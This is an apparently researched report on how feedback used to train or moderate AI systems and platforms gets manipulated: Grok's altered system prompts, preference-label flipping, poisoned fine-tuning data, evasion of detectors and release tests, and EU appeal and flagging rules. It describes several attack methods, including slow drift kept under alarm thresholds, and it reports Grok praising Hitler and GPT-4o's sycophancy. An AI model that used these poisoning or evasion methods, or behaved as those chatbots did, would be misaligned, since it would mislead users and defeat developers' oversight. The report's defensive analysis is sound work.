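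The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. Grok began bringing up the "white genocide" conspiracy theory about South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Neowin reported that xAI did not name the person, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reported that it did not explain how they had got such access without anyone noticing at first.

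The change was closer to manipulation by an insider than to an override, because the person who made it had no authority to do so. xAI responded by publishing Grok's system prompts, adding checks on changes and setting up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI admitted that the person had got around an existing review process.

These measures protect xAI against a rogue employee, but much less against decisions by its owner. In June 2025 Grok, citing government data, told a user that the American right had been responsible for more political violence than the left since 2016. Musk called this a "major fail" and accused Grok of parroting the media, according to Gold in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*. Within three days he had promised a major update.

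Musk asked X users to reply with "divisive facts" for use in training, meaning claims that were politically incorrect but true. He planned for a new version of Grok to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and for xAI to then retrain the model on the result, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"*.

PolitiFact found that the replies to Musk's request included claims that second-hand smoke is harmless and that Michelle Obama is a man. Axios reported that they also included Holocaust denial. The request would have produced a skewed sample even if every reply had been true, because Musk asked his own audience for one kind of claim. Nobody outside xAI knows whether the company trained on any of the replies.

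For users, this was closer to capture than accountability, because they had no comparable way to defend an answer based on government data. Musk's supporters could still call it accountability, since he was openly correcting what he saw as media bias in his own product.

By early July Grok's published instructions were to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate, according to Fortune (2025). Outsiders could read these instructions because xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts in May, which is a point in favour of publishing them. Publication didn't stop Grok from praising Hitler in posts on July 8, which the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that fights antisemitism, called irresponsible and dangerous, nextpit reported.

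### Comparing the cases

The same four questions that help to identify manipulation in ratings and reports also separate these cases.

| Case | Real and distinct? | Truthful? | Open? | Comparable voice for others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's critics | Probably | Yes, about the images | Yes | Partly; Google still wanted varied images |
| #Keep4o | Mostly, as far as anyone knows | Apparently sincere | Yes | Doubtful |
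| Starbuck and Meta | Yes | Meta apologised for the false answers | The lawsuit, but not all the terms of the settlement | No known counterpart |
| "Woke AI" order | Yes | Mostly a matter of values | Yes | Comments on the GSA clause |
| "Divisive facts" | Unknown | Often not | Yes | No |
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Unknown | No | No | No |

Only the secret change to Grok's prompt fails on both truth and openness. Most of the other cases are weakest on the last question. A company can't fix that by checking accounts for fraud, because the people complaining can be real and honest and still be the only ones it hears from.

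The political direction of the pressure doesn't explain the pattern either. The Anti-Defamation League criticized Grok, and civil liberties groups objected to the GSA clause, as openly as others campaigned against Gemini. Starbuck's role would raise the same concern if Meta had given it to a progressive activist after a lawsuit and declined to say who else it consulted.

### Whether the answers changed because of the pressure

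The best test of cause and effect came from xAI. After Grok's posts about Hitler, xAI's engineers ran ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes. According to the statement reproduced by Willison (2025), they traced the behaviour to three lines in Grok's instructions. These told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

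This is good evidence that the instructions changed the answers, but only xAI could run the tests. It doesn't show why anybody wrote the instructions. Musk's complaints about Grok in June are a likely reason, but the instruction to match a post's tone could have been an attempt to make Grok livelier. That instruction also gave users some control, since a hateful post would invite a hateful reply.

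Comparisons by outsiders are much weaker evidence. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler found that a later version of Grok promoted fringe views on climate change in a way that earlier versions hadn't, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. Dessler knows the subject, but his comparison was informal. The article also quotes Grok's explanation that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral, but this adds little because a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of its developers' motives. Meta and Starbuck gave no figures to support their claim of "tremendous strides" against bias.

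A better test would ask a model the same questions many times before and after a campaign, and have people score the answers without knowing which version wrote them. It would also need to compare the model with others whose developers had faced no such pressure. Suppose a chatbot's answers moved 8 points to the right on a political scale after a lawsuit, while its rivals' answers moved 6 points over the same months. The lawsuit could then explain about 2 points, and the rest would probably have happened without it.

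This method works badly for the "woke AI" order, which applies to every company that sells language models to the government. If all of them responded, a comparison between them would show no effect. Under Vought's rules, agencies may ask suppliers for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, which could be another source of data. A tester might ask for a joke about a Democratic president and then one about a Republican, and check whether the model treats the requests alike. If agencies or suppliers published scores from before and after July 2025, readers could see whether a supplier's model had shifted.

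## Technical safeguards and what they cost honest users

Software can help limit abuses such as one person voting from fifty accounts or a wave of false reports, though it can't determine whether a lawsuit or a public campaign should change a model. Companies have several safeguards against such abuses, but nearly all of them also discard, delay or discourage some honest feedback.

### Limiting each person's share of the data

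The simplest safeguard limits how much of the training data can come from one source. Bursztein, drawing on Google's experience with spammers, advised companies to prevent a few users or IP addresses from supplying a large fraction of the data. A company can cap the number of examples it takes from each user, or give each additional example from the same user less weight.

Suppose 100,000 honest users send one report each and 1,000 hostile accounts send 50 each. The hostile accounts supply 50,000 of the 150,000 reports, or 33%. If the company counts only one report per account, their share falls to about 1%. A gentler rule could count a user's first report in full, the second as one half, the third as one third, and so on. Fifty reports would then count as about 4.5, and the hostile share would be about 4%.

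In this example the cap doesn't affect the honest users, because each had only one thing to report. But people who find many real errors would lose most of their influence. On Grokipedia, a strict cap could have thrown out a lot of good work by its few very active contributors. A company can reduce this loss by applying the cap only to training data and still fixing every error a prolific user reports.

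Caps also give attackers a reason to get more accounts. Under the one-report rule, an attacker would need 50,000 accounts to get back to a third of the reports. Meta traced a batch of more than ten times that many, 575,000 accounts, to Pakistan. Bursztein blamed the widespread use of rate limits for a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses.

An overall cap also misses concentrated attacks. If 500 of the honest reports concern one seller, and all 1,000 hostile accounts report that seller, two-thirds of the reports about the seller are hostile, even though hostile reports are still 1% of the total. The company would have to check the shares within each subject, where it may have too few honest reports for comparison.

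X's recalculation of note scores without its most active raters is a version of this safeguard. Bursztein didn't say what limits Gmail applies.

A developer can also limit the influence of individual comparisons, whoever sent them. In the simplified form of DPO that Yang and colleagues attacked, a developer can calculate how large a push flipping each label would add, without knowing which labels an attacker has flipped. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes giving less weight to the comparisons with the largest pushes, or removing as many of them as an attacker could plausibly have flipped.

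The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons after flipping the 48,000 most influential labels. They measured how far each model's answers were from those of a model trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. The distance was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 with reduced weights and 0.018 with removal. Against an attacker with a particular target, adding removal to a simpler technique that keeps a model close to its starting point improved results by only 9%.

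These attacks flipped 30% of labels, which the researchers call a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. When attackers flipped well under 20%, the defence could do more damage than the attack. The defence's worst-case bound, which a developer can calculate in advance, is also never better than the equivalent bound for ordinary DPO, because it adds the loss from discarded honest data. The defence removes the comparisons in which the two answers differ most, and these may be the ones where honest raters' labels were most informative. A company would have to expect a very large attack for the defence to be worth using.

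### Weights that grow with a record of accuracy

A company can give more weight to people whose past input proved useful. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a way to do this for systems that recommend films, books or websites.

Their "influence limiter" works out recommendations for one person, or for a group who all get the same ones. Each time a rater rates an item, the system records how much this changed the prediction shown to that person. If the person later rates the item too, the system can tell whether the rater made the prediction more or less accurate, and it adjusts the rater's credit. It then scales down the rater's next rating so that

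greatest possible harm ≤ net good the rater has done so far + c/n.

The operator chooses n, the number of fake accounts it wants to withstand, and c, the total damage it will tolerate from them. Each account can do at most c/n more harm than good, so n accounts together can do a net harm of at most c. A rater who wants as much influence as possible does best by rating honestly.

This protection gives newcomers little influence at first. If c is 1 and n is 1,000, a new rater can do at most 0.001 of harm, so their ratings barely count. Suppose each useful rating earns as much credit as the rater was allowed to risk. The allowance then doubles each time and passes 1 after ten ratings. With protection against a million accounts, it would take twenty ratings. Somebody who rates two answers a month would need five months to gain full influence in the first case and ten in the second.

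Resnick and Sami proved that any method that limits the damage from n fake accounts to c must discard some information from each honest rater. The amount grows with the logarithm of n/c, because it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed person from a lucky guesser. No useful system can withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, because it would have to ignore every rater.

These are mathematical results about a proposed method, and the letter reports no deployment. The method also relies on people to later judge the recommendations they receive. This works for films, but a chatbot company usually trains one model for everybody, and its users will disagree about which ratings were useful. An honest minority could get a poor record just by disagreeing with most people.

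In Truong and colleagues' simulations, X's filter on raters' records failed once dishonest raters could decide the verdicts on notes. The influence limiter is less vulnerable to this because it doesn't rely on a vote among raters to determine who was accurate. But it counts only the immediate effect of a rating, and Resnick and Sami warn that attackers can easily anticipate how a rating will mislead later predictions. It also appears to treat all errors alike, so an account could build up credit on a hundred unimportant items and use it on one that matters.

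When there is no later judgment to check ratings against, a developer could weight raters by how consistent they are. Ghafouri and colleagues found that this would affect many ordinary people. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In one dataset, when the same person rated two near-identical prompts, the scores were at least 15 points apart about a fifth of the time. In another, with looser matching, this happened more than a third of the time.

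Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of this inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it in advance and has to ask people the same question twice. Asking twice is practical with paid raters but not with chatbot users. The less consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, so favouring consistent raters would make a model stricter even if nobody had attacked it. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such filtering produces better reward models.

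### Detecting accounts that act together

A platform can also look for accounts that report the same targets, vote the same way or act at the same time. X does this on Community Notes with what Selvam and colleagues call co-rater clique detection. They left it out of their tests, so their results don't show how many attackers it catches or how many genuine groups it mistakes for attackers.

Even an accurate detector will mostly flag honest complaints if attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of 100,000 complaints are part of a coordinated attack, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the honest ones. It flags 900 attack complaints and 1,980 honest ones, so 69% of the flagged complaints are honest. That share is much lower during a large attack.

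| Coordinated share of 100,000 complaints | Hostile complaints flagged | Honest complaints flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 96% |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 69% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 17% |
| 30% | 27,000 | 1,400 | 5% |

Automatically discarding every complaint the detector flags would therefore be sensible during a flood of false reports but unfair on a normal day. In the 1% case, the company could have staff check all 2,880 flagged complaints, which would take 480 hours at ten minutes each.

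Detectors work well when attackers have to behave unusually. Bursztein wrote that Google spotted people mining cryptocurrency on its free cloud computers because the machines' use of resources changed drastically. But a hostile thumbs-up looks the same as an honest one, and detectors have done poorly in recent tests on training data.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied companies that train models on conversations contributed by users. They mixed 100 bad examples into 5,040 good ones. The bad examples looked like ordinary mathematics exercises but made the model more likely to repeat questions other people had contributed. With only 50 bad examples, the share of those questions that the researchers could recover almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.8% on one model.

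Researchers tried three anomaly detectors on different parts of the text and asked a language model to judge each example. Half of the ten setups caught none of the bad examples. The best caught 39% of them, and 63% of what it flagged was harmless. The language model caught 4%, and 98% of what it flagged was harmless. This attack used example conversations rather than ratings, but a company that trains on its users' chats would face the same problem.

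Poisoned preference comparisons are also hard to detect. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) describes an attack on image generators through the preference data that trains their reward models. Detectors set to flag 5% of clean comparisons caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones, while random flagging would have caught 5%. If a detector had the same rates on 100,000 complaints, 1% of them hostile, it would flag at most 86 hostile complaints and 4,950 honest ones.

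Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, had more success by looking inside the reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features, and picked out 32 related to safety. They then scored about 102,000 comparisons by how much each one taught the model to prefer safe answers. When they discarded the lowest-scoring 4%, the larger of their two reward models improved from 94.9 to 96.5 on a safety test. Discarding 10% raised it only to 95.8, and they think the extra removals included rare borderline cases that help the model. The discarded comparisons were ordinary poor labels, so the test doesn't show that the method would catch comparisons submitted by an attacker.

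False alarms probably also fall unevenly on honest users. If a moderation model misreads a word in a minority language, speakers of that language will complain, perhaps within a few hours, and many will cite the same posts. Some will know each other and share links. Drivers stuck behind the same wreck will file nearly identical reports within minutes. Detectors are therefore most likely to flag honest people when they share a grievance, which is also when a company most needs to hear from them. One way to check such complaints is to ask other users chosen by the platform, as X does with its solicited ratings.

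There seems to be no public account of how OpenAI or Anthropic screens chatbot ratings for manipulation, or how many honest ratings they discard, so users can't tell whether their feedback is used.

### Identity checks and personhood credentials

Caps, records and detectors all work better when each account belongs to a different person. X's phone-number check costs an attacker only a few dollars per account. Checking a passport or driving licence makes fake accounts much harder to create, but it also lets the company identify its critics.

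*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that reveals less. An issuer, such as a government, confirms that somebody is a real person, perhaps by meeting them or examining a physical document, and gives them at most one digital credential. When the person signs up for a service, their device proves that they hold a valid credential without showing which one, and gives the service a pseudonym used only there. The service can then tell if they try to open a second account, and if it bans them, they can't simply return under another name. Neither the issuer nor the services can link a person's pseudonyms, even if they pool their records.

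Pseudonyms would let a chatbot company cap each person's share of the ratings, or take a median across people, without learning anybody's name. The company could still link all the ratings and conversations from one pseudonym.

Adler and colleagues favour having several credential issuers so that none becomes too powerful, but one person might then get a credential from each. A thousand hostile people with five credentials each could run 5,000 accounts, though that is still far fewer than they could run with email addresses. Credentials also don't stop real people from coordinating. They might have blocked the duplicate accounts in the Vietnamese network that falsely reported activists, but not the authentic ones.

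Credentials would create several problems for honest users. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Older people may find the process frustrating. Some people will speak less freely because they fear that a government can trace what they say, even if the cryptography prevents it. If people decline to get a credential, others may discount what they write or call it disinformation. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, describe these risks themselves and don't recommend a particular design.

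The best-known system in use is World ID, from a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It scans people's irises with a device called the Orb, and has offered them cryptocurrency for taking part. An executive said at an event that about 18 million people had been scanned, according to Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren’t buying it*. That is about 0.2% of the world's population, so a chatbot company that accepted ratings only from them would hear from very few of its users. Regulators in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Kenya and several other places have banned the project or taken action against it.

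Coverage may also become less even. The company plans to shrink its presence in most markets and concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. It will charge businesses that use its checks and keep them free for people who enrol. Its recent deals include Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder, and it launched tools for banks in October, as Singal (2026) reported in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*. These customers have money or safety at stake in each check, but a company that collects thumbs-up clicks may not think a check is worth the price.

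Matt Moynahan, who runs the security company GetReal Security, complained that World built its system for people like "a 19-year-old in Nairobi signing up for $40 in tokens". If that is roughly what it takes to get someone to enrol, an attacker could probably pay people similar amounts to lend their accounts. This would be much more expensive than buying dormant accounts in bulk, but a company that wants to flood a rival with complaints could afford it. World also lets verified people authorise AI agents to act for them, so one person could have software write fifty complaints a day under a single valid identity. The company receiving the complaints would still need to limit how many each person can file.

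### Testing the retrained model before release

Companies can also test how feedback has changed a model before releasing it, even if they never find out who sent the bad feedback. Bursztein recommended comparing each retrained classifier with its predecessor, for instance by running both on the same traffic while acting only on the old one's decisions, which engineers call a dark launch. A company can also release the new version to a small share of users, or run it on past data. Bursztein also recommended a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal material that every new version must classify correctly before release. Cursor's pre-release tests are a safeguard of this kind.

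Comparing each version with the previous one can miss gradual changes. If an alarm sounds only when more than 2% of decisions change, an attacker who shifts 1% of them at each update could change a fifth of all decisions in twenty updates without setting it off. With a five-hour update cycle like Cursor's, this would take about four days. Comparing each new version with one from several months earlier would catch the drift, but it would also flag everything the model had properly learned since then.

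A fixed test set can find only the problems it covers. OpenAI's tests before the flattering GPT-4o update included none for sycophancy. Shi and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness with a deliberate attack. They used safety scores to pick the 5% of comparisons that taught the most caution, then flipped their labels. The smaller reward model's safety score fell from 92 to 72, but its score on ordinary chat rose from 89 to 91, so a developer who tested only chat would have thought the model had improved. Flipping only 0.5%, chosen in the same way, reduced the safety score to 83, while flipping 5% at random barely changed it.

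Company staff have to build the test set from sources other than the feedback channel, since an attacker who can add to the test set can make a corrupted model pass. They also have to keep it up to date, or it will block honest corrections. Suppose a lender's test set includes applicants with career breaks, labelled as correct refusals because the old model refused them. If the lender retrains the model after successful appeals from parents, the better model will fail the test. This harms the people whom the old system treated wrongly, and it is hard to notice because the release process seems to be working.

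### Keeping feedback away from penalties

Bursztein gave his firmest advice about reports against other people: "Don't create a direct loop between feedback and penalization." The company should first assess whether the feedback is authentic and then combine it with other signals. If a platform hides any post that gets ten reports, anybody with ten accounts can hide any post. An attacker gains much less if ten reports only move the post up a review queue.

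This rule hurts people who are really being harassed, because the abuse stays up while they wait for a decision. A platform can take a milder step in the meantime, such as limiting the post's spread. But this also gives attackers part of what they want, because a few hours of reduced visibility can cover most of the time a news story is relevant.

Companies still create these loops. The scam against Instagram creators relied on automatic penalties after repeated complaints. If Instagram counted only complaints that a reviewer had upheld, a blackmailer's tenth false complaint would do no more harm than the first. Google's handling of copyright notices was also close to a direct loop, but engineers can't fix this alone because the law encourages quick removals.

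### Keeping one person's remedy apart from the model

A similar separation can protect the model itself. When somebody wins an appeal, the company corrects that decision immediately but changes the model only after reviewers have checked whether the case is part of a pattern. Amsterdam's parking system works roughly like this, but for chatbots and lending models the approach is mostly a proposal.

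Keeping appeals separate from rule changes lets a lender be generous with individuals. If an appeal affects only one loan, the lender can give the applicant the benefit of the doubt, because a lie costs it one bad loan. If each successful appeal also changed the rules, the lender would have to treat every applicant's story as a possible attack on its model. Reviewers can also examine a random sample of refusals, which would include people who never appeal and contain few cases invented by an attacker.

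Separating individual appeals from changes to the model harms people who have the same problem but haven't complained. Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses 100 people a month, and 20 of them appeal and win. If the lender takes three months to confirm the pattern and change the model, another 240 people will get a wrong refusal and no remedy. The lender could reduce this number by reopening past refusals once it has confirmed the mistake. The separation also makes it easy for a lender that profits from the mistake to keep reversing refusals for the few who appeal and never change the model.

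### What to publish

Publishing a system's code and data helps both auditors and attackers. X publishes the Community Notes code and, after a 48-hour delay, all ratings. Researchers used this material to find weaknesses in the scoring, and X then added a defence. Outsiders could not have done this research on a company that keeps its scoring secret.

An attacker can use the same published data. Selvam and colleagues trained a small model on it to predict, from a note's text alone, how X's algorithm would score the note. Their simulated accounts used these predictions to choose votes that would put the accounts where the attacker wanted on the viewpoint scale. The delay prevents an attacker from seeing the current scores, but the predictions were good enough without them. X's terms prohibit both training models on the notes and manipulating the ratings, but they are unlikely to stop a determined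 attacker.

Bursztein recommended almost the opposite approach for spam filters and similar systems. Companies should reveal as little as possible to people who probe a system, delay any feedback, and avoid detailed error codes or confidence scores. This makes sense against spammers, who test thousands of messages to see what gets through. In appeals, it leaves honest people with a rejection and no reason, so they can't tell what evidence would have helped.

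Companies could partly resolve this conflict by choosing safeguards that don't depend on secrecy. Asking randomly chosen users for their opinion still works when everyone knows the method, whereas a detector with a fixed threshold loses much of its value once attackers know the threshold.

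## Legal rules and independent review as safeguards

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's 2022 law on online services, requires a company that restricts a post or an account to explain the decision to the user. As a result, companies in the EU often can't reject appeals without giving reasons, even to keep information from attackers. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the explanation must give the facts and the rule behind the decision, state whether the company used automated means, and describe how to seek redress. The law exempts deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so platforms don't have to explain their filters to spammers.

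### Rights to contest a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. They are allowed only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the basis is a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person the right to have a human at the company intervene, to put their side of the case and to contest the decision. Article 22(3) doesn't oblige the company to change its model afterwards.

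A company can try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a draft circulated among member states in early 2026 dropped the change.

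Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, to design them so that human overseers can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. The Act doesn't specify what a company should learn from those overrides, but Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist, where appropriate, attempts to manipulate their training data. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into them.

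These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into products, the duties start on August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade association.

Article 85 lets anyone who believes somebody has broken the Act complain to a national regulator. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in certain decisions about them. Both articles are outside the chapter that the amendment delayed, so they appear to have applied since August 2, 2026. But Article 86 depends on the delayed chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so people may find it hard to use before December 2027.

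None of these laws requires a chatbot company to collect ratings or act on them. A general-purpose chatbot isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and an unhelpful answer is rarely a decision with legal effects. Collecting ratings, the channel most exposed to feedback poisoning, is therefore largely voluntary, and the company can filter them without telling anyone how.

### Complaints to platforms

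Social networks and marketplaces have stricter duties. Article 20 of the DSA gives users at least six months to challenge a platform's decision free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up have the same right. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. Meta's users describe rejections within minutes, which look doubtful under EU law. Small companies are exempt.

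Compliance with the DSA is patchy. KPMG compared the independent audits that the act requires and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially those on complaints, trusted flaggers and misuse. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026), received more than 2,000 complaints about possible breaches in 2025. Most were about inadequate reasons for decisions and reporting tools that were hard to use.

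Still, people use the complaint systems heavily. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the reports of the very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for the second half of 2025. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) gives more detail on one company.

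| Complaints | Period | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All platforms (European Commission) | Since the DSA began to apply | 165 million | 30% |
| Very large platforms (Maynard) | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39% |
| Google Shopping (Google) | January to June 2025 | 1.8 million | 73% |
| Google Maps, excluding ads (Google) | January to June 2025 | 2.1 million | 61% |
| Google account closures and notices about ads (Google) | January to June 2025 | 0.6 million | 7% |

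The Google percentages leave out complaints that ended without a decision. Maynard's total leaves out 17.8 million complaints about Google Search, because Google didn't report their outcomes.

### What a high reversal rate means

A reversal rate of 73% covers only the decisions that people appealed. Google says that users in the EU appealed fewer than 0.07% of Google Shopping's automated decisions, and that it overturned fewer than 0.05% of the total. The decisions that nobody appealed could be nearly all correct or include many mistakes.

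A worse platform can even have a lower reversal rate. Suppose two platforms each remove a million posts and review every appeal correctly.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals against wrong removals | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Appeals against correct removals | 5,000 | 80,000 |
| Reversal rate | 50% | 20% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes, but its appeal button may be so easy to find that many people who broke the rules press it too.

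Reviewers who accept most explanations will also produce a high reversal rate, even when the original decisions were right, and the rate will rise further once scammers learn which explanations work. Some platforms restrict first and expect to reverse decisions later. Google reports that most of YouTube's reversals concern limits on creators' advertising income, and it calls this "an expected outcome". A creator can still lose a few days' income to a cautious filter.

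A random sample of all decisions is more informative. Google's reviewers checked such a sample for Maps and found that its automated decisions about users' contributions were right 88% of the time. The figure was 72% for contributions in Maltese and 76% for those in Irish. Google was judging its own system, but an outside auditor could use the same method.

Comparisons between platforms or periods are less reliable. From the first half of 2025 to the second, YouTube's reversal rate fell from 56% to 9.6%, while the number of complaints rose from about 490,000 to 7 million. That probably reflects a change in what YouTube counted more than in how it decided. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 with the individual decisions they had sent to an EU database.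 The two should match, but Snapchat reported 2,961 actions in response to ordinary notices of illegal content in one source and about 1.76 million in the other.

### Outside dispute bodies

Users who lose an internal complaint can go to an independent body under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The body's decisions don't bind the platform, which only has to engage with the body in good faith. The platform pays most of the cost, so a body has some reason to side with users to attract more of them, although the law forbids linking reviewers' pay to the outcome.

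Few people go this far. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 that ended in a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Maynard says the data can't show whether this is because only strong cases get that far or because platforms review their own decisions too leniently.

A third explanation is that much of the 85.5% may reflect platforms failing to take part. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the work of one of these bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. It received more than 24,000 disputes and made about 10,300 decisions, taking 65 days on average. In 7,378 of those decisions, or 72%, the platform never sent the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. Including these default decisions, users won 88% of the time. Where the centre could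 review the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions.

People who have lost accounts get the least from this process. More than 5,000 of their disputes were eligible, but the centre received enough material to decide fewer than 150, and it overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Platforms sometimes say they can't find the content. YouTube told reporters in 2025 that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards (*YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*), but the two have since agreed on how to share data.

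Winning a dispute doesn't guarantee a remedy either. Google reported that it implemented none of the 66 verdicts that went against it in the first half of 2025. That is a small number, and Google may have settled other disputes before a verdict.

Three civil society groups that campaign against hate speech, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 disputes in which the centre reviewed content. It agreed with them 68% of the time. The groups are real, act openly and are usually right, so this isn't manipulation. But their cases skew the centre's picture of moderation towards posts that should have come down, and it has passed those cases to the European Commission for a report on risks across the platforms. The groups have little influence on the platforms, because the centre knows of only a handful of cases in which a platform carried out its decision.

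### Trusted flaggers

Anyone can notify a platform of illegal content, but Article 22 gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers. These are organisations that a national regulator has recognised as expert, accurate and independent of the platforms. A platform must review their notices first, but it still makes the decision itself.

Trusted flaggers have so far sent a tiny share of the notices that platforms receive. They sent 22 of the 741,820 that YouTube received in the first half of 2025. In the following six months, the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied reported about 3,500 actions in response to notices from trusted flaggers and about 1.15 million in response to notices from everyone else.

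The flaggers themselves report very different numbers. Point de Contact, a French trusted flagger, sent 29,640 notifications in 2025, and platforms removed the content in 97% of cases, according to Better Internet for Kids. Either most of these notifications went to other services, or the platforms count them differently.

A removal rate of 97% may show that a flagger is careful, or that platforms don't examine its notices closely. The difference matters if one group gains control of a flagger. Regulators can investigate a flagger that sends many inaccurate notices, suspend it during the investigation and revoke its status. Flaggers must also publish annual reports. These checks would miss accurate but one-sided reporting unless the regulator compared the flagger's notices with a random sample of similar posts. Funding is another weakness. A study of trusted flaggers cited by Trujillo and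 colleagues is titled "There is literally zero funding", and a flagger without its own funds may come to depend on a sponsor with an interest in what it reports.

Some American critics think the whole system is already captured. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat Part II* (2026), a report by its Republican staff, calls the DSA the culmination of a European effort "to silence political opposition". Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, replied to such criticism that about 35% of challenges to large platforms' decisions had succeeded, which he called "the opposite of censorship", PPC Land reported. This is only partly convincing, because restored posts show that the law helps people whose posts were wrongly removed, but not whether fear of fines makes platforms remove more in the first place. The Commission's stronger evidence is that 99% of moderation decisions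 in the first half of 2025 enforced the platforms' own rules, although a platform could also tighten its rules to please a regulator.

### Penalties for abusing a channel

Article 23 of the DSA guards against abuse of these channels by requiring platforms to suspend the processing of notices and complaints from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. The text, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Online Platforms*, requires platforms to warn the person first and limit the suspension to a reasonable period. They must assess each case, considering how many of the person's submissions were unfounded, what share of the total they made up and, where possible, what the person intended.

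Platforms rarely suspend people for filing false reports. Maynard counted 438 suspensions for unfounded notices in the second half of 2025, compared with 1,654,304 for unfounded complaints, and concludes that platforms suspend far more people for junk appeals than for junk reports. The size of that gap is doubtful, because YouTube accounts for 1,516,915 of the suspensions for complaints. Google said in its previous report that YouTube doesn't restrict users' ability to complain, and instead listed 114,362 blocked appeals about YouTube ads. If the later figure also counts ad appeals, it doesn't represent 1.5 million people. Even without YouTube, suspensions over complaints outnumber those over notices by about 300 to one.

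False notices may be common even though few people are suspended for filing them. In the first half of 2025, Google Maps received 930,825 notices alleging defamation, presumably mostly about reviews of businesses. Google took about 919,000 actions on Maps because it considered the content illegal, and software handled roughly two-thirds of all notices without human involvement. One notice can lead to several actions, so these figures don't give an exact success rate, but they suggest that a business can probably get a bad review removed by calling it defamatory, whether or not the review is true. In the same period, Google suspended 67 people across all its services for repeatedly filing unfounded legal notices.

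Article 23 is also poorly suited to coordinated attacks. It applies to those who "frequently" submit manifestly unfounded notices, so 500 accounts that each file one false report may escape it. It doesn't cover believable false reports either, because they aren't manifestly unfounded.

Under the rule, a platform could suspend an honest person who complains a lot. Google's Maps software makes more mistakes in Maltese than in English, so Maltese speakers have more reason to complain, and a reviewer who doesn't know the language may misjudge their complaints. When Google suspends someone over legal notices, for up to six months it closes their new requests without assessing them, even if they are justified. The person can appeal by letter. The warning and the case-by-case assessment reduce this risk, and so would checking a sample of a suspended person's new complaints. Platforms could also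 suspend people only from the channel they abused.

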